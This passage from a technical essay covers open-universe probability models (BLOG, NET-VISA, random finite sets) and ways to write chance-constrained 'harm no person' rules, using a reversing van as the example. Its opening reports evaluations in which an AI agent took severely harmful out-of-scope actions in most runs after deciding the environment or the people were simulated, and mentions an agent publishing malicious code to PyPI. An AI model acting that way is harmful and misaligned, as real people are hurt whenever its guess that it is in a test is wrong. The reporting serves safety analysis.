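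A list of company names would not have been enough in that case, because the real company and the fictional one had the same name. The list has to identify particular machines, for example by their network addresses. It may also be wrong. Anthropic mistakenly wrote in its prompts that there was no internet access, and a criminal could lie and say that a real hospital is a training target. The agent therefore can't treat its instructions as conclusive when everything it observes contradicts them.

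Other tests measure restraint, and in these the testers hope the agent will take the invented people for real ones. Anthropic built one such simulated exercise, whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In about three quarters of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in its reasoning. In the rest, it accepted that the computer systems were real but described the people it met as bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both the systems and the people were real.

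The models in these runs were right that they were in a simulation. But an agent that attacks whenever it concludes that its surroundings are simulated will attack real people whenever that conclusion is wrong, as both sets of incidents show it can be. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is in a simulation.

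Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they notice they are being tested. If an agent treated every party outside its permitted scope as real, its guess about whether it was in a test would not affect how it treated them, and its record in simulations would be a better guide to its conduct elsewhere than it is for today's models.

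Evaluators could run the same exercise with added signs of realism and again with added signs of simulation, and check that the agent holds back equally in both. Equal rates of restraint alone prove little, however. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its code, such signs made no clear difference, and it went ahead almost half the time either way.

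## Probability models that leave open what exists

An agent that publishes code in a public library cannot list the strangers who will install it, and a van cannot list the people behind a stack of pallets, but both can estimate how many there are. Older probability models do this badly because they start from a fixed set of variables. Such a model can represent uncertainty about whether loader number 3 is at the bay only if someone has already included a loader number 3 in it.

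*BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a language for open-universe probability models, in which the number of objects is uncertain. The name is short for Bayesian logic, and Stuart Russell helped design the language.

### Three lines about a loading yard

A BLOG model is a recipe for generating possible worlds at random. In slightly simplified notation, the loading yard needs three lines:

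```
#Person ~ Poisson(2)
InPath(p) ~ Bernoulli(0.1)
#Detection(Source = p) ~ Bernoulli(0.9)
```

The first line is a number statement, which adds objects to the world. It draws the number of people from a Poisson distribution, which suits things that turn up independently. If the average is 2, the yard has nobody in it 13.5% of the time, one person 27% of the time, and two people also 27% of the time. The distribution sets no upper limit on the number of people.

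The second line is a dependency statement, which sets a property of objects that already exist. It puts each person p in the van's path with probability 0.1.

The third line is a number statement with an origin function. For each person, it adds one detection with probability 0.9, or none otherwise. The origin function, Source, maps each detection to the person who caused it. *Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming* (2018), which gives a formal account of the language, calls this an inverse map. In this model, a person causes every detection, so there are no false alarms. The model also assumes that people in the van's path are as easy to detect as anyone else.

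These lines precisely define an "unseen person" as a person p for whom no detection d has Source(d) = p. An entity list can't express this, because it has no entries for the people it lacks.

To generate a world, a program works through the lines in order and multiplies the probabilities of the values it draws. One run might go like this:

1. The number of people is 3 (probability 0.180).
2. Persons 1 and 2 are out of the van's path and person 3 is in it (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081).
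3. The detector finds persons 1 and 2 and misses person 3 (0.081 again).

The probability of this world is 0.180 × 0.081 × 0.081, or about 0.0012. Two other worlds are the same except that person 1 or person 2 is the one in danger. Together the three worlds have a probability of about 0.0036, which is the chance that the yard holds three people and the detector misses exactly one, who is also the only one in the path. The probability of any statement is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. That includes "reversing harms no person", which earlier was just true or false in each world.

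A world's probability is a single product only if there is one way to generate it. As *Unifying Logic and Probability* explains, this is why each object in BLOG carries a record of its origin. The article's example has one to three geological regions, each with or without an earthquake and with up to four houses. Each house may or may not have a burglary, and its alarm may or may not sound, which makes four combinations. Each region therefore has 2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682 possible outcomes, and the model allows 682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374 worlds. The yard model allows infinitely many, since the Poisson distribution has no maximum.

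Milch and colleagues proved that every BLOG model defines exactly one probability distribution over its worlds, provided that its statements do not depend on one another in a circle. Some rival languages, such as the popular Markov logic network, which attaches weights to logical formulas, handle changing numbers of objects less well. According to *Unifying Logic and Probability*, weights trained with a given number of objects do not carry over to a different number, and adding irrelevant objects can change the answer to a question by any amount. A van using such a model might change its estimate for one bay because somebody parked more lorries elsewhere.

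### How many people has the van missed?

Suppose the detector has reported *k* people. The probability that *m* more are present is proportional to the probability of k + m people in the yard, times the probability of detecting exactly k of them:

2^(k+m)/(k + m)! × (k + m)!/(k! m!) × 0.9^k × 0.1^m

After the common factors cancel, the only part that varies with m is 0.2^m/m!, so m has a Poisson distribution with an average of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The chance of at least one unseen person is therefore 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%, whereas it would be zero under a model with a closed list of people.

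Each unseen person has a 10% chance of being in the path, so the average number of unseen people in the path is 0.02. If reversing would hit anyone standing there, the risk after a single look is 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2% per manoeuvre.

The result does not depend on k, so the chance of an unseen person is 18% whether the detector has reported nobody or ten people. That is hard to believe of a real yard. It follows from the first line of the model, which fixes the average at exactly 2. Ten detections therefore count as a fluke and give the van no evidence about whether the yard is busy.

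The remedy is to treat the average as uncertain too. A Gamma distribution is a standard choice for an unknown rate, and Russell suggests one for the rate of earthquakes. With a shape parameter of 2 and a rate parameter of 1, the expected average number of people is still 2 before the van looks, as if somebody had counted two people on one earlier visit. If a detector that finds 90% of people then sees k of them, the count rises by k and the number of visits by 0.9, so the new estimate of the average is (2 + k)/1.9. The expected number of unseen people is a tenth of that estimate.

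| People detected | Expected number unseen | Chance of at least one unseen | Chance of one in the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 19% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 30% | 3.6% |

In this case, seeing people is evidence that more people are present. A van that checks only the entries on its list treats a yard with five people standing well clear of its path the same as an empty yard, even though the risk is more than three times as high when the five people are there.

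Detections can also be evidence about one particular unseen person. Suppose loaders always work in pairs, with an average of one pair present. The model needs one more number statement, for crews, and each person gets a crew as their origin. If the detector reports one person, the partner must be there too, so the chance of an unseen person is 100%. If it reports nobody, someone is there only if it missed both members of a pair, and the chance of that is 1%. The first model, which treats people as independent, has the same average number of people and the same miss rate but gives 18% in both cases.

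### Searching through worlds of different sizes

The yard is simple enough to solve with a formula, but most models require sampling. The usual method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from one world that fits the observations and repeatedly proposes a small change. It accepts or rejects each change so that, over a long run, it spends time in each world in proportion to that world's probability. In an open universe, a change may add or remove an object.

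Take the yard model with its average fixed at 2, and suppose the current world contains nobody except the people on the van's list. At each step the program tosses a coin to propose either one more unseen person or one fewer. (If there is nobody to remove, the world stays as it is.) It accepts with probability

min(1, p(new) q(old | new) / (p(old) q(new | old)))

where p is the probability of a world and q the chance of proposing one world from the other. The coin makes the two q terms equal, so only the p terms matter. Going from no unseen people to one has a ratio of 0.2, so the program accepts one such proposal in five. Going from one to two has a ratio of 0.1. Every removal makes the world more probable, so the program always accepts it. In the long run it spends 82% of its steps with nobody unseen, 16% with one person and 2% with more, which agrees with the formula.

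A full world can contain far more detail than a question needs. In *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures*, Milch and Russell (2012, first presented in 2006) made the method practical by sampling partial worlds. Their task was to decide which citations refer to the same publication. If a world holds 1,000 publications and the citations mention only 200, the titles of the other 800 don't affect the answer, so the software never fills them in. Milch and Russell prove that the answers still converge to the right ones, provided that the partial worlds do not overlap and each contains enough detail to answer the question.

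For the rule "harm no person", the unseen people correspond to those 800 uncited publications, and they are the people the rule most needs to cover. The software includes them if asked whether the van will hit anyone, but not if asked only whether it will hit anyone it has detected. Milch and Russell note that questions that sum or count over objects may require the software to represent such objects one by one, which slows the search.

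### Deciding which records match

Open-universe models also assign a probability to whether two observations are of the same object. *Swift* (2016), a paper on faster software for BLOG, describes a standard example, an urn that holds anywhere from 1 to 20 balls, with each number equally likely. Somebody draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back before the next draw. With N balls, the chance of drawing the same one twice is 1/N, which averages 18% over the 20 possibilities. If blue and green are equally common and the observer misreads the colour one time in ten, two reports of the same colour raise the probability that it was the same ball to 26%. Reports of different colours lower it only to 7%, because one report may be wrong.

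A company that lists a customer as Katherine Jones in one record and Kate Jones in another has the same problem, with misspelt names in place of misread colours. In the BLOG model for citations, researchers with names write publications with titles, and each citation copies the names and title of one publication, with abbreviations and errors. To work backwards from the citations, the software picks two similar ones. If they currently refer to one publication, it may split them by adding a second publication. If they refer to two, it may merge them. Such splits and merges cause trouble in tracking, but here the software can undo each one if the alternative fits the evidence better.

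Milch and Russell compared several programs on four sets of 295 to 514 citations. The scores are the share of true groups that each program recovered exactly:

| Set of citations | Matching by phrases | Hand-tuned open-universe model | General BLOG software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| Reinforcement | 79% | 94% | 78% |
| Reasoning | 86% | 96% | 89% |
| Constraint | 89% | 93% | 91% |

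The hand-tuned model, by Hanna Pasula and colleagues, made far fewer errors than phrase matching. The general software did only a little better than phrase matching on three sets and slightly worse on the fourth, although its last sample on that set scored higher than the average shown here. Milch and Russell attribute the gap between the two models to Pasula's more detailed model of names and citation formats and better-tuned proposals. Leaving the number of publications open was therefore not enough for good results, and much of the accuracy came from detailed knowledge of how people write citations.

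### Earthquakes and nuclear tests

The largest practical test is monitoring for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A worldwide network of stations monitors for underground explosions, and software must infer from their signals which events took place. *NET-VISA*, by Arora, Russell and Sudderth, describes a system that treats this as an open-universe problem, in which an unknown number of events occur, each with a time, place, depth and magnitude. Each wave from an event produces either one detection or none at each station, and detection is more likely when the event is strong and nearby. Stations also generate false alarms, which make up 90% of all detections.

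The older software groups the detections into events by rules of thumb. According to *Unifying Logic and Probability*, it missed 27.4% of 27,294 events with magnitudes between 3 and 4 in 2009, while NET-VISA missed 11.1%. Both percentages are shares of a list of known events, so they don't count events missing from that list. Records from dense regional sensor networks provide a partial check, and they show that NET-VISA finds up to 50% more real events than the UN's expert analysts include in their final bulletins.

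A model's assumptions about where things can exist also matter for safety rules. NET-VISA learns from history where earthquakes happen, but it assumes that an explosion could happen anywhere, as the treaty's rules require. A competing technique compares new signals with recordings of past events nearby. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that few monitoring systems have adopted this technique because it cannot detect events in places with no recorded history, which is where a secret test might take place. A vehicle that learned where to expect pedestrians using only data from crosswalks would have the same weakness.

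NET-VISA has worked alongside the older software since January 2018 instead of replacing it. Analysts see only the events that it adds to the bulletin they have already reviewed. Le Bras, of the treaty organisation, says full replacement would require "sufficient confidence". Ali, Qorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, found that NET-VISA increased the number of events in the analysts' bulletin by about 4.6%. That is much less than the drop in missed events would suggest, presumably because the analysts were already finding many of the events that the older software missed.

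### Random finite sets

Engineers who track aircraft and ships developed similar models using random finite sets, in which both the number of members and their properties are random. The engineer Ronald Mahler built a theory of tracking on this idea, and several real-time trackers use it.

In one common version, each track has a probability that it corresponds to a real object. If that probability is *r* and the detector finds a real object with probability *d*, then a look that finds nothing changes r to

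r(1 − d)/(1 − rd)

With r = 0.5 and d = 0.9, this is the calculation for the loader at the bay, and it gives the same 9%.

A separate part of the tracker handles objects that have never had a track. It stores a density, the expected number of undetected people per square metre. When a look finds nobody new, the software multiplies the density at each point by the chance of missing someone there. Between looks, it spreads the density out to allow for people walking and adds some at the gate for new arrivals.

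Suppose the yard covers 400 square metres and holds two people on average, spread evenly, or 0.005 per square metre. Pallets completely hide 40 square metres from the van. After one look, the expected density of unseen people in the visible part falls to a tenth, leaving 360 × 0.0005 = 0.18 unseen people there on average. The density behind the pallets is unchanged, so the expected number there is 40 × 0.005 = 0.2. More than half of the expected unseen people are therefore behind the pallets, in a tenth of the yard. The expected number of unseen people is 0.005 on ten square metres of open ground in the van's path and 0.05 on the same area behind the pallets.

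A density of this kind is quick to update and covers both missed people and hidden ones. However, it represents people as points with positions and speeds, and does not naturally represent crews, employers or consent. BLOG can describe all of these, but its search is slower. For example, the radar model in *Unifying Logic and Probability* can handle aircraft in formation with only small changes to the program.

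### Can a van afford the calculation?

In 2015, Russell called general-purpose inference for these languages "too slow". On the citation task, the general BLOG software took about five times as long as a program written by hand for the same model. NET-VISA, the treaty organisation's software, uses an algorithm written specially for it even though it can take minutes to produce a bulletin, whereas a van needs an answer within a fraction of a second.

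Much of the delay comes from proposing values that don't fit the observations. In *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues (2012) explain that the default method draws new values without regard to the observations that depend on them. If a laser return places somebody within one square metre, and the program proposes positions anywhere in a yard of 400 square metres, only about one proposal in 400 is useful. Their alternative also weighs each possible value by how well it fits those observations, and it never rejects a draw. Translating the model into specialised code helps too, and experiments with BLOG have shown speedups of more than 100 times.

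Software can also save time by reasoning about groups. If everybody in a group affects the answer in the same way, the software can calculate for one person and raise the result to the power of the group's size. This requires knowing the size. *Exploring Unknown Universes in Probabilistic Relational Models* (Braun and Möller, 2020) extends the method to groups of unknown size by repeating the calculation for each plausible size and weighting the results by how likely each size is.

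Ge, Juba and Nilsson (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes*, go further by proving a limit on their system's running time. The system takes general rules and known limits on probabilities, and works out what they imply for any individual, named or not. In their example, anyone in a love triangle with Antony and Cleopatra has at least a 75% chance of being at war with Antony, and everybody else in the universe is in such a triangle. Checking each person separately would never finish. But if no rule mentions more than three individuals, three invented names can stand in for all the people without names, because the rules don't distinguish between them. If the number of individuals per rule and the complexity of the proof are fixed, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of named individuals and rules. Nobody can know in advance how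 complex a proof a question needs.

The method produces bounds on probabilities and cannot represent the assumption that two events are independent. For the detector that misses a person in 10% of frames, it can only put the chance of ten misses in a row between zero and 10%, whereas assuming independence would give one in ten billion. The wide range may be better for a safety rule, since it does not rest on an assumption that often fails on the road. The method is weaker on identity, because Ge and colleagues treat different names as different individuals. It could cover the strangers in the yard but could not represent uncertainty about whether Kate and Katherine Jones are the same customer.

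### Where does the first estimate come from?

Using a distribution such as Poisson(2) for the number of objects requires someone to choose the 2. Carbonetto, Kisyński and colleagues argue in *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic* (2012) that in many fields it is unreasonable to expect a user to specify such a distribution before seeing any data. Their extension of BLOG replaces it with a Dirichlet process, which allows for an unlimited number of objects. After N observations, the probability that the next one concerns a new object is α/(α + N), where α is a number the designer chooses. With α = 1 and nine observations, that probability is 10%.

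The modeller still has to make a choice, but of α rather than the number of people. The formula also gives only the chance that the *next sighting* will be of somebody new, whereas the van needs an estimate of how many people are there whom it may never sight.

A model with a closed list of entities also relies on an assumption about what exists, and a more extreme one than an open model does. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026), a paper on software faults, proves this for kinds of fault. The classical model, which covers only the kinds already observed, is the special case of a more general model in which unseen kinds have probability zero. Evidence can correct an estimate of 2 people or 0.1 people, but it cannot correct an estimate of zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

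Data quickly correct the first estimate. If the van makes 100 visits to the same yard and detects 450 people in total, the estimated average becomes (2 + 450)/(1 + 90), or about 4.97. Starting with a shape of 8 instead of 2 would raise it only to about 5.03.

The detection rate is a harder problem, because the van's own counts of detected people cannot determine it, however many visits the van makes. An average of 1.8 detections per visit fits an average of two people and a detector that finds 90% of them, but it fits an average of 3.6 people and a detector that finds half of them equally well. In the first case the average number of unseen people is 0.2. In the second it is 1.8, with an 83% chance of at least one. Somebody has to measure the detection rate independently, in conditions like those of the yard, for example by using a second sensor or comparing detections with sign-ins at the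 gate.

### Kinds of entity that nobody modelled

A BLOG program leaves open how many people exist but fixes what kinds of thing can exist. If it has number statements only for people and forklifts, none of its possible worlds contains a dog. Future of Life Institute's *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, a research proposal, distinguishes "known unknowns", which a probability model describes, from "unknown unknowns", which it leaves out. In this open-universe model, the number of people is a known unknown, but dogs remain an unknown unknown.

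Adding a number statement for "other objects" partly solves the problem, and some detectors now provide the information it needs. *Decoupled PROB* (2025) addresses camera images that contain kinds of object absent from training. Its network learns the probability that something is an object separately from the probability of each kind given that it is an object. If something is clearly an object but resembles no known kind, the network labels it "unknown" and keeps it on the list. A person can later name it so that the network learns the new kind. Detecting objects and classifying them conflict: merely choosing candidates by how well they matched known kinds made the network worse at finding unknown ones.

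A catch-all category also needs a cautious description. The Uber software in Tempe had one, "other", and treated everything in it as stationary.

### Systems without an entity list

Some learned driving systems use a single network to turn camera images into steering commands, and a language model acting as an agent takes in text and produces text. Neither has to keep a list of entities that an engineer can inspect, so it is unclear where a number statement would go. This is the most serious objection for current AI, because these probability models may not describe the systems that need the rule.

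One reply is to keep the open-universe model outside the van's steering network, as a monitor. The network can work in any way, while the monitor estimates how many people may be in the yard and how likely the proposed movement is to hit one. The rule is about people, so checking it requires some representation of them anyway. But the monitor depends on its own detector, and a person whom both systems miss is protected only by the monitor's estimate of how many people may be present but undetected.

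Language models may also be able to write the probability models. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), a language model writes a small probabilistic program for the situation at hand, and ordinary inference then runs on it. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) has a language model propose explanations in a mix of English and code, and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) applies the same idea to robots. Its system, PiLoT, turns a description in words into a program, samples scenes that fit the description, and runs them through a physics simulator.

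Having a language model write the program would help with unmodelled kinds of entity, since a language model has information about dogs, for example. The evidence so far is indirect, because the models in the 2025 paper and the one on language and code were judged by how well they match human reasoning, and people overlook bystanders too. A language model can also omit the number statement that matters. But its program is short and readable, so a reviewer or a second model can check it for omissions.

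For the agent that published malicious code on PyPI, the missing line would have specified the number of strangers who install a new package in an hour. If the average is 15, the chance that nobody installs it in that hour is about one in three million. Even if the average is one, the chance is only 37%. With this line, the agent could not have concluded that its code would reach only its intended target, but it could still have dismissed the strangers as simulated.

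## Ways to write the rule when the number of people is uncertain

An open-universe model can assign a probability to "reversing harms no person", but the rule sets no minimum for that probability. A designer has to decide what the van must establish before it may reverse, and can write that requirement in at least five ways. In the formulas below, L is the van's entity list, P is a probability according to its model, N(a) is the number of people that action *a* harms, and ε (epsilon) is a limit that the operator chooses.

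- Best guess: ∀x ∈ L* ¬Harms(a, x), where L* is the single most likely list of the people present
- Per-person limit: ∀x ∈ L, P(Harms(a, x)) ≤ ε
- Any-victim limit: P(N(a) ≥ 1) ≤ ε
- Expected-number limit: E[N(a)] ≤ ε, where E is the average over all possible worlds, weighted by their probabilities
- Worst-case rule: N(a) = 0 in every possible world that the evidence does not rule out

The per-person and any-victim limits are chance constraints, which means that they keep the probability of a bad outcome below a stated limit.

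Suppose the van in the loading yard has tracked nobody in its path. Under the open-universe model, the risk from unseen people is still about 2%, which is above the operator's limit of 0.5%.

| Rule | What the van finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | The most likely number of people in the path is zero | Reverse |
| Per-person limit | Everyone on the list is well clear | Reverse |
| Any-victim limit | A 2% chance of hitting somebody, against a limit of 0.5% | Stop |
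| Expected-number limit | 0.02 people hit on average, against a limit of 0.005 | Stop |
| Worst-case rule | Somebody unseen could be in the path | Stop, perhaps for good |

Under the any-victim and expected-number limits, the van may still be able to reverse if a second sensor checks its path. If that sensor also misses 10% of people, independently of the first, and finds nobody new, the expected number of unseen people in the path falls from 0.02 to 0.002, and both limits allow the van to reverse. If the second sensor misses the same people as the first, the risk stays at 2% and somebody has to walk round the van and check.

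Repeated looks cannot satisfy the worst-case rule. In this model, a detector can miss the same person any number of times in a row, so it is always possible that somebody is in the path.

### Planning on the best guess

A rule based on the best guess reduces the van's usefulness least, because the van stops only for people on one list. It also makes planning easier. Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026) explain in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* that a robot that plans for the most likely outcome can use ordinary planning software that can't handle uncertainty, and replan when something unexpected turns up. A set of workshop slides, *What Does a Household Robot Need To Know?*, recommends that a robot treat unknown objects the same way, by considering only the objects it knows about, adding any new one it detects, and replanning. The slides give a strong reason: planning with an open-ended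 set of objects is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every such problem.

Replanning after a surprise is sensible for a robot that opens a cupboard and finds an extra cup, but it comes too late for a van that discovers an extra person by hitting them. Phiquepal and Toussaint add that the method assumes some outcomes are much more likely than others. The most likely number of people can also be a poor guide to whether anyone is there. If the average number of unseen people in the path were 0.9, the most likely number would still be zero, although the chance of at least one would be 59%.

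Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, compared robot controllers that act on a single estimate of each object's position with one that uses the whole probability distribution. In simulation, the robot had to keep four moving objects within its sensor's field of view without being told how many there were. The controller that used each object's average estimated position lost sight of at least one object in 49 of 100 runs, and the one that used each object's most likely position did so in 31. The controller that used the whole distribution failed in 5 runs when the risk of losing any object was limited to 20%, and in none when it was limited to 1%. The estimates came from the same tracker each time, so the difference came from how much of the uncertainty the controller used. The task did not involve avoiding harm.

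### Twenty people at 1 percent each

Current planners often use the per-person limit. *U-OBCA* (2026), a method for steering a vehicle among obstacles whose positions are uncertain, limits the collision probability separately for each known obstacle. So does *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025), which turns the limit into a distance that the robot must keep. In its example, that distance is 1.72 metres when the obstacle's position is very uncertain and 0.86 metres when the variance is a tenth as large. A van with such a rule must keep a greater distance from someone it has barely glimpsed than from someone whose position it has measured well. This improves on the best guess, and the software has only one simple condition to check per person.

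The trouble is that small risks to many people add up. Suppose the van crosses a yard with 20 people in it, and each has a 1% chance of being hit. With a limit of 1% per person, the van may go. If the risks are independent, the chance that it hits somebody is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If the 20 stand in one group, so that the van hits all of them or none, the chance that it hits anyone is only 1%. That chance can never exceed 20%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (Boole's inequality).

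A planner can use this result to keep the total risk below a limit. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) replaces one overall limit with separate limits that add up to it. To keep the total for 20 people under 0.5%, an equal split gives each of them 0.025%. But this wastes most of the allowance when most of the people are far away. If 19 people have a risk of 0.001% each and one person near the van has a risk of 0.4%, the total is 0.419%, which is acceptable, but the manoeuvre is ruled out because 0.4% exceeds the individual limit. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) reports that dividing the risk evenly, however near the obstacles are, makes it hard to plan in cluttered places. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) reports that even the best split tends to be quite conservative in practice.

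However the planner divides the allowance, it has to reserve some for people who are not on the list. In the yard, unseen people alone account for 2%, four times the whole allowance.

The per-person limit does have one advantage over a limit on the total, which is that it caps each person's risk. With only a total limit of 0.5%, the planner may put the entire risk on one worker who stands by the gate every day. A designer who cares about how the risk is shared can require both limits.

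### Where "for every" stands

The per-person limit and the any-victim limit use almost the same symbols in a different order. Written out in full, they are

∀x ∈ L, P(Harms(a, x)) ≤ ε

P(∃x (Person(x) ∧ Harms(a, x))) ≤ ε

The symbol ∃ means "there is". The per-person limit requires a low probability of harm for each known person. The any-victim limit requires a low probability that the van harms at least one person.

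When x is outside the probability, the software has to pick an individual from its list and then work out how likely that individual is to be harmed. When x is inside, the software checks whether anybody is harmed in each possible world. The person harmed may differ between worlds and may be somebody the van has never detected.

Adding hypothetical people to the list does not make the two rules equivalent. Suppose the designer divides the van's path into 100 squares and adds one possible person for each. The 2% risk then comes to about 0.02% per entry, so every entry is below the 0.5% limit and the van reverses. In an extreme case, a person is asleep in one of 1,000 scrap containers, and nobody knows which. Each container has only a 0.1% chance of holding the person, although one of them certainly does. A press that checks each container separately against a 0.5% limit will therefore crush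 them all, including the occupied one.

When a system chooses between actions, the order in which it chooses and averages over possible worlds also matters. The probabilities in an example from Wang and Khardon (2010), *Relational Partially Observable MDPs*, can be applied to a van choosing between two loading bays. Bay 1 is clear with a probability of 70%, bay 2 with a probability of 90%, and at least one of them with a probability of 97%. If the van can't find out more, it should choose bay 2 and accept a 10% risk. A planner that picks the better bay in each possible world and then averages over the worlds calculates a risk of only 3%. That figure assumes that the van uses bay 1 in some worlds and bay 2 in others, although it can't tell those worlds apart. With a limit of 5%, the planner would approve a manoeuvre that carries twice the permitted risk. Wang and Khardon correct this by fixing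 the action before averaging over the worlds.

### Any victim, or how many?

Han and colleagues start from the any-victim limit and show that it can turn into an expected-number limit. Their tracker uses random finite sets and treats the number of objects in any area as Poisson. If the expected number of people in the danger zone is Λ (capital lambda), the chance that the zone is empty is e^(−Λ). Requiring this to be at least 1 − ε is the same as requiring

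Λ ≤ ln(1/(1 − ε))

A probability limit of 0.5% corresponds to a cap of 0.00501 on the expected number, so in the yard it makes almost no difference which one the operator writes down. Han and colleagues point out that one could state the cap directly, but they prefer the probability because its meaning is clearer.

The two limits can lead to different decisions when people are in groups. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 0.1% chance of hitting a bus with 40 people on board, and would injure all of them. It meets an any-victim limit of 0.5%, but the expected number of injuries is 0.04, eight times an expected-number limit of 0.005. The any-victim limit counts injuring 40 people the same as injuring one. If every available action is certain to hurt somebody, that limit gives the van no reason to prefer the action that hurts the fewest, but the van can still rank the actions by expected number of injuries.

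The expected number is also easier to calculate, because it is the sum of the individual risks. A planner that uses Boole's inequality and keeps this sum under a limit is applying an expected-number limit to the people on its list, even if its designers describe it as a limit on the chance of any collision. The drawback is that an expected-number limit is stricter. The expected number is never lower than the chance of any victim, so with the same ε this limit forbids every action that the any-victim limit forbids and some that the any-victim limit allows.

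Han and colleagues also tested the any-victim limit by simulating a robot among moving obstacles, 100 times in each of three settings. With a limit of 5%, the robot collided in 1, 0 and 0 runs. A controller that kept its distance from the obstacles' current positions but ignored their movement collided in 19, 24 and 64. Much of that improvement probably comes from predicting movement rather than from allowing for an unknown number of obstacles. In the two settings where the robot had a destination, the cautious version took 4.5 seconds instead of 3.5 in one and 4.1 instead of 2.4 in the other, and it ran out of time in 5% and 8% of runs. The calculation took less than 3 milliseconds on average on a laptop, which is fast enough for a van.

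The guarantee can fail when people are hidden from the robot. The tracker adds possible objects only in response to measurements, so someone who steps out of hiding can enter the danger zone without warning, and no steering at that moment can restore the limit. Han and colleagues leave a margin for changes in the tracker's estimates by planning for a lower risk than the one they want to guarantee. If the robot plans for 1% in order to stay under 5%, the expected number of objects in the danger zone can rise by about 0.04 in one update. That margin covers small corrections to a known object's position, but a person who appears from behind the pallets raises the expected number by about 1.

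The remedy is to count people who may be hidden before they appear. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this for cars. It assumes that a hidden stretch of road may contain "phantom vehicles" and assigns more risk to a longer stretch. It sets two limits on the risk, each of which yields a maximum speed. One applies to the car's intended path, and the other to a fallback path in case a vehicle emerges. The two limits let the car keep moving while the fallback remains available.

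### Limits that rest on wrong probabilities

A chance constraint limits the risk that the software calculates, which may not be the actual risk. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) tests how much this matters. A simulated robot drove along a corridor full of pedestrians, and its chance of colliding with any pedestrian it was tracking was limited to 5% at each time step. The researchers then made the robot's estimates overconfident or underconfident.

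When the software underestimated the uncertainty in the robot's position and the pedestrians' movements, it calculated an average risk of 0.09% in the most crowded scene, but the robot was within collision distance of someone in 4.8% of time steps.

Exaggerating the uncertainty about the pedestrians made the robot slower and more reliable, and it completed 95% of its runs. But exaggerating the uncertainty about the robot's own position as well halved the calculated risk. The robot sped up from 0.72 to 0.80 metres per second and completed only 67% of its runs.

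Serfling and colleagues attribute this to *probability dilution*. Suppose the van's estimate narrows a person's position to an area of 20 square metres, and its next move would cover one of them. The risk is 5%, and the van stops. If the estimate narrows the position only to a yard of 400 square metres, the risk for the same move is 0.25%, and the 0.5% limit allows it. So a designer who is unsure of the probabilities can't make a chance constraint safe just by assuming more uncertainty. The worst-case rule avoids this problem, because a wider range of possible positions can only forbid more moves.

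### What it costs to be safe in every case

Defenders of the worst-case rule, such as Nyberg and colleagues, keep it usable by ruling out some possible worlds in advance, including any where the sensors miss someone in plain view. The yard model includes those worlds, so the van never moves.

Phiquepal and Toussaint show that much of the cost comes from how the planner prepares for the worst case. In their simulation, a car drives past pedestrians who may or may not step into the road. An ordinary worst-case planner assumes that the nearest one will. Their own planner produces a plan shaped like a tree, in which all the branches share the first second and then divide, one for each way the situation might turn out. Every branch has to be safe, so the car can always stop, but the planner gives unlikely branches less weight when it chooses a speed. These are the average speeds in metres per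 second with 80 pedestrians per kilometre:

| Share of pedestrians who cross | Nearest assumed to cross | Tree-shaped plan | Intentions known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0 | 8.6 | 12.4 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 7.1 | 9.9 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

When crossings are rare, the tree recovers about half the speed that the simple worst-case plan gives up. Less speed can be recovered when crossings are common, because even a car with perfect information about everyone's intentions would have to drive slowly.

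The same method helps with false alarms. In a second test, the car met about 900 possible obstacles in half an hour, 90% of which did not exist, and the detector gave each a probability of being real. The tree-shaped plan avoided every real obstacle. It also removed 65% of the extra penalty for sharp steering and lost speed that comes from treating every report as certain. Both tests assume that the car learns the truth soon enough to act on it, and both concern entries already on the list. A planner could add a branch for a person stepping out from behind a lorry, but computing time grows with the number of branches, and in the obstacle test each uncertain object doubles that number.

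A designer can also relax the worst-case rule by ignoring improbable worlds. If the ignored worlds have a combined probability of at most 0.5%, an action that harms nobody in the remaining worlds also satisfies the any-victim limit. The van in the yard still could not move under this relaxed rule. Worlds with somebody in its path have a combined probability of 2%, so at least 1.5% would remain.

### One manoeuvre or ten thousand

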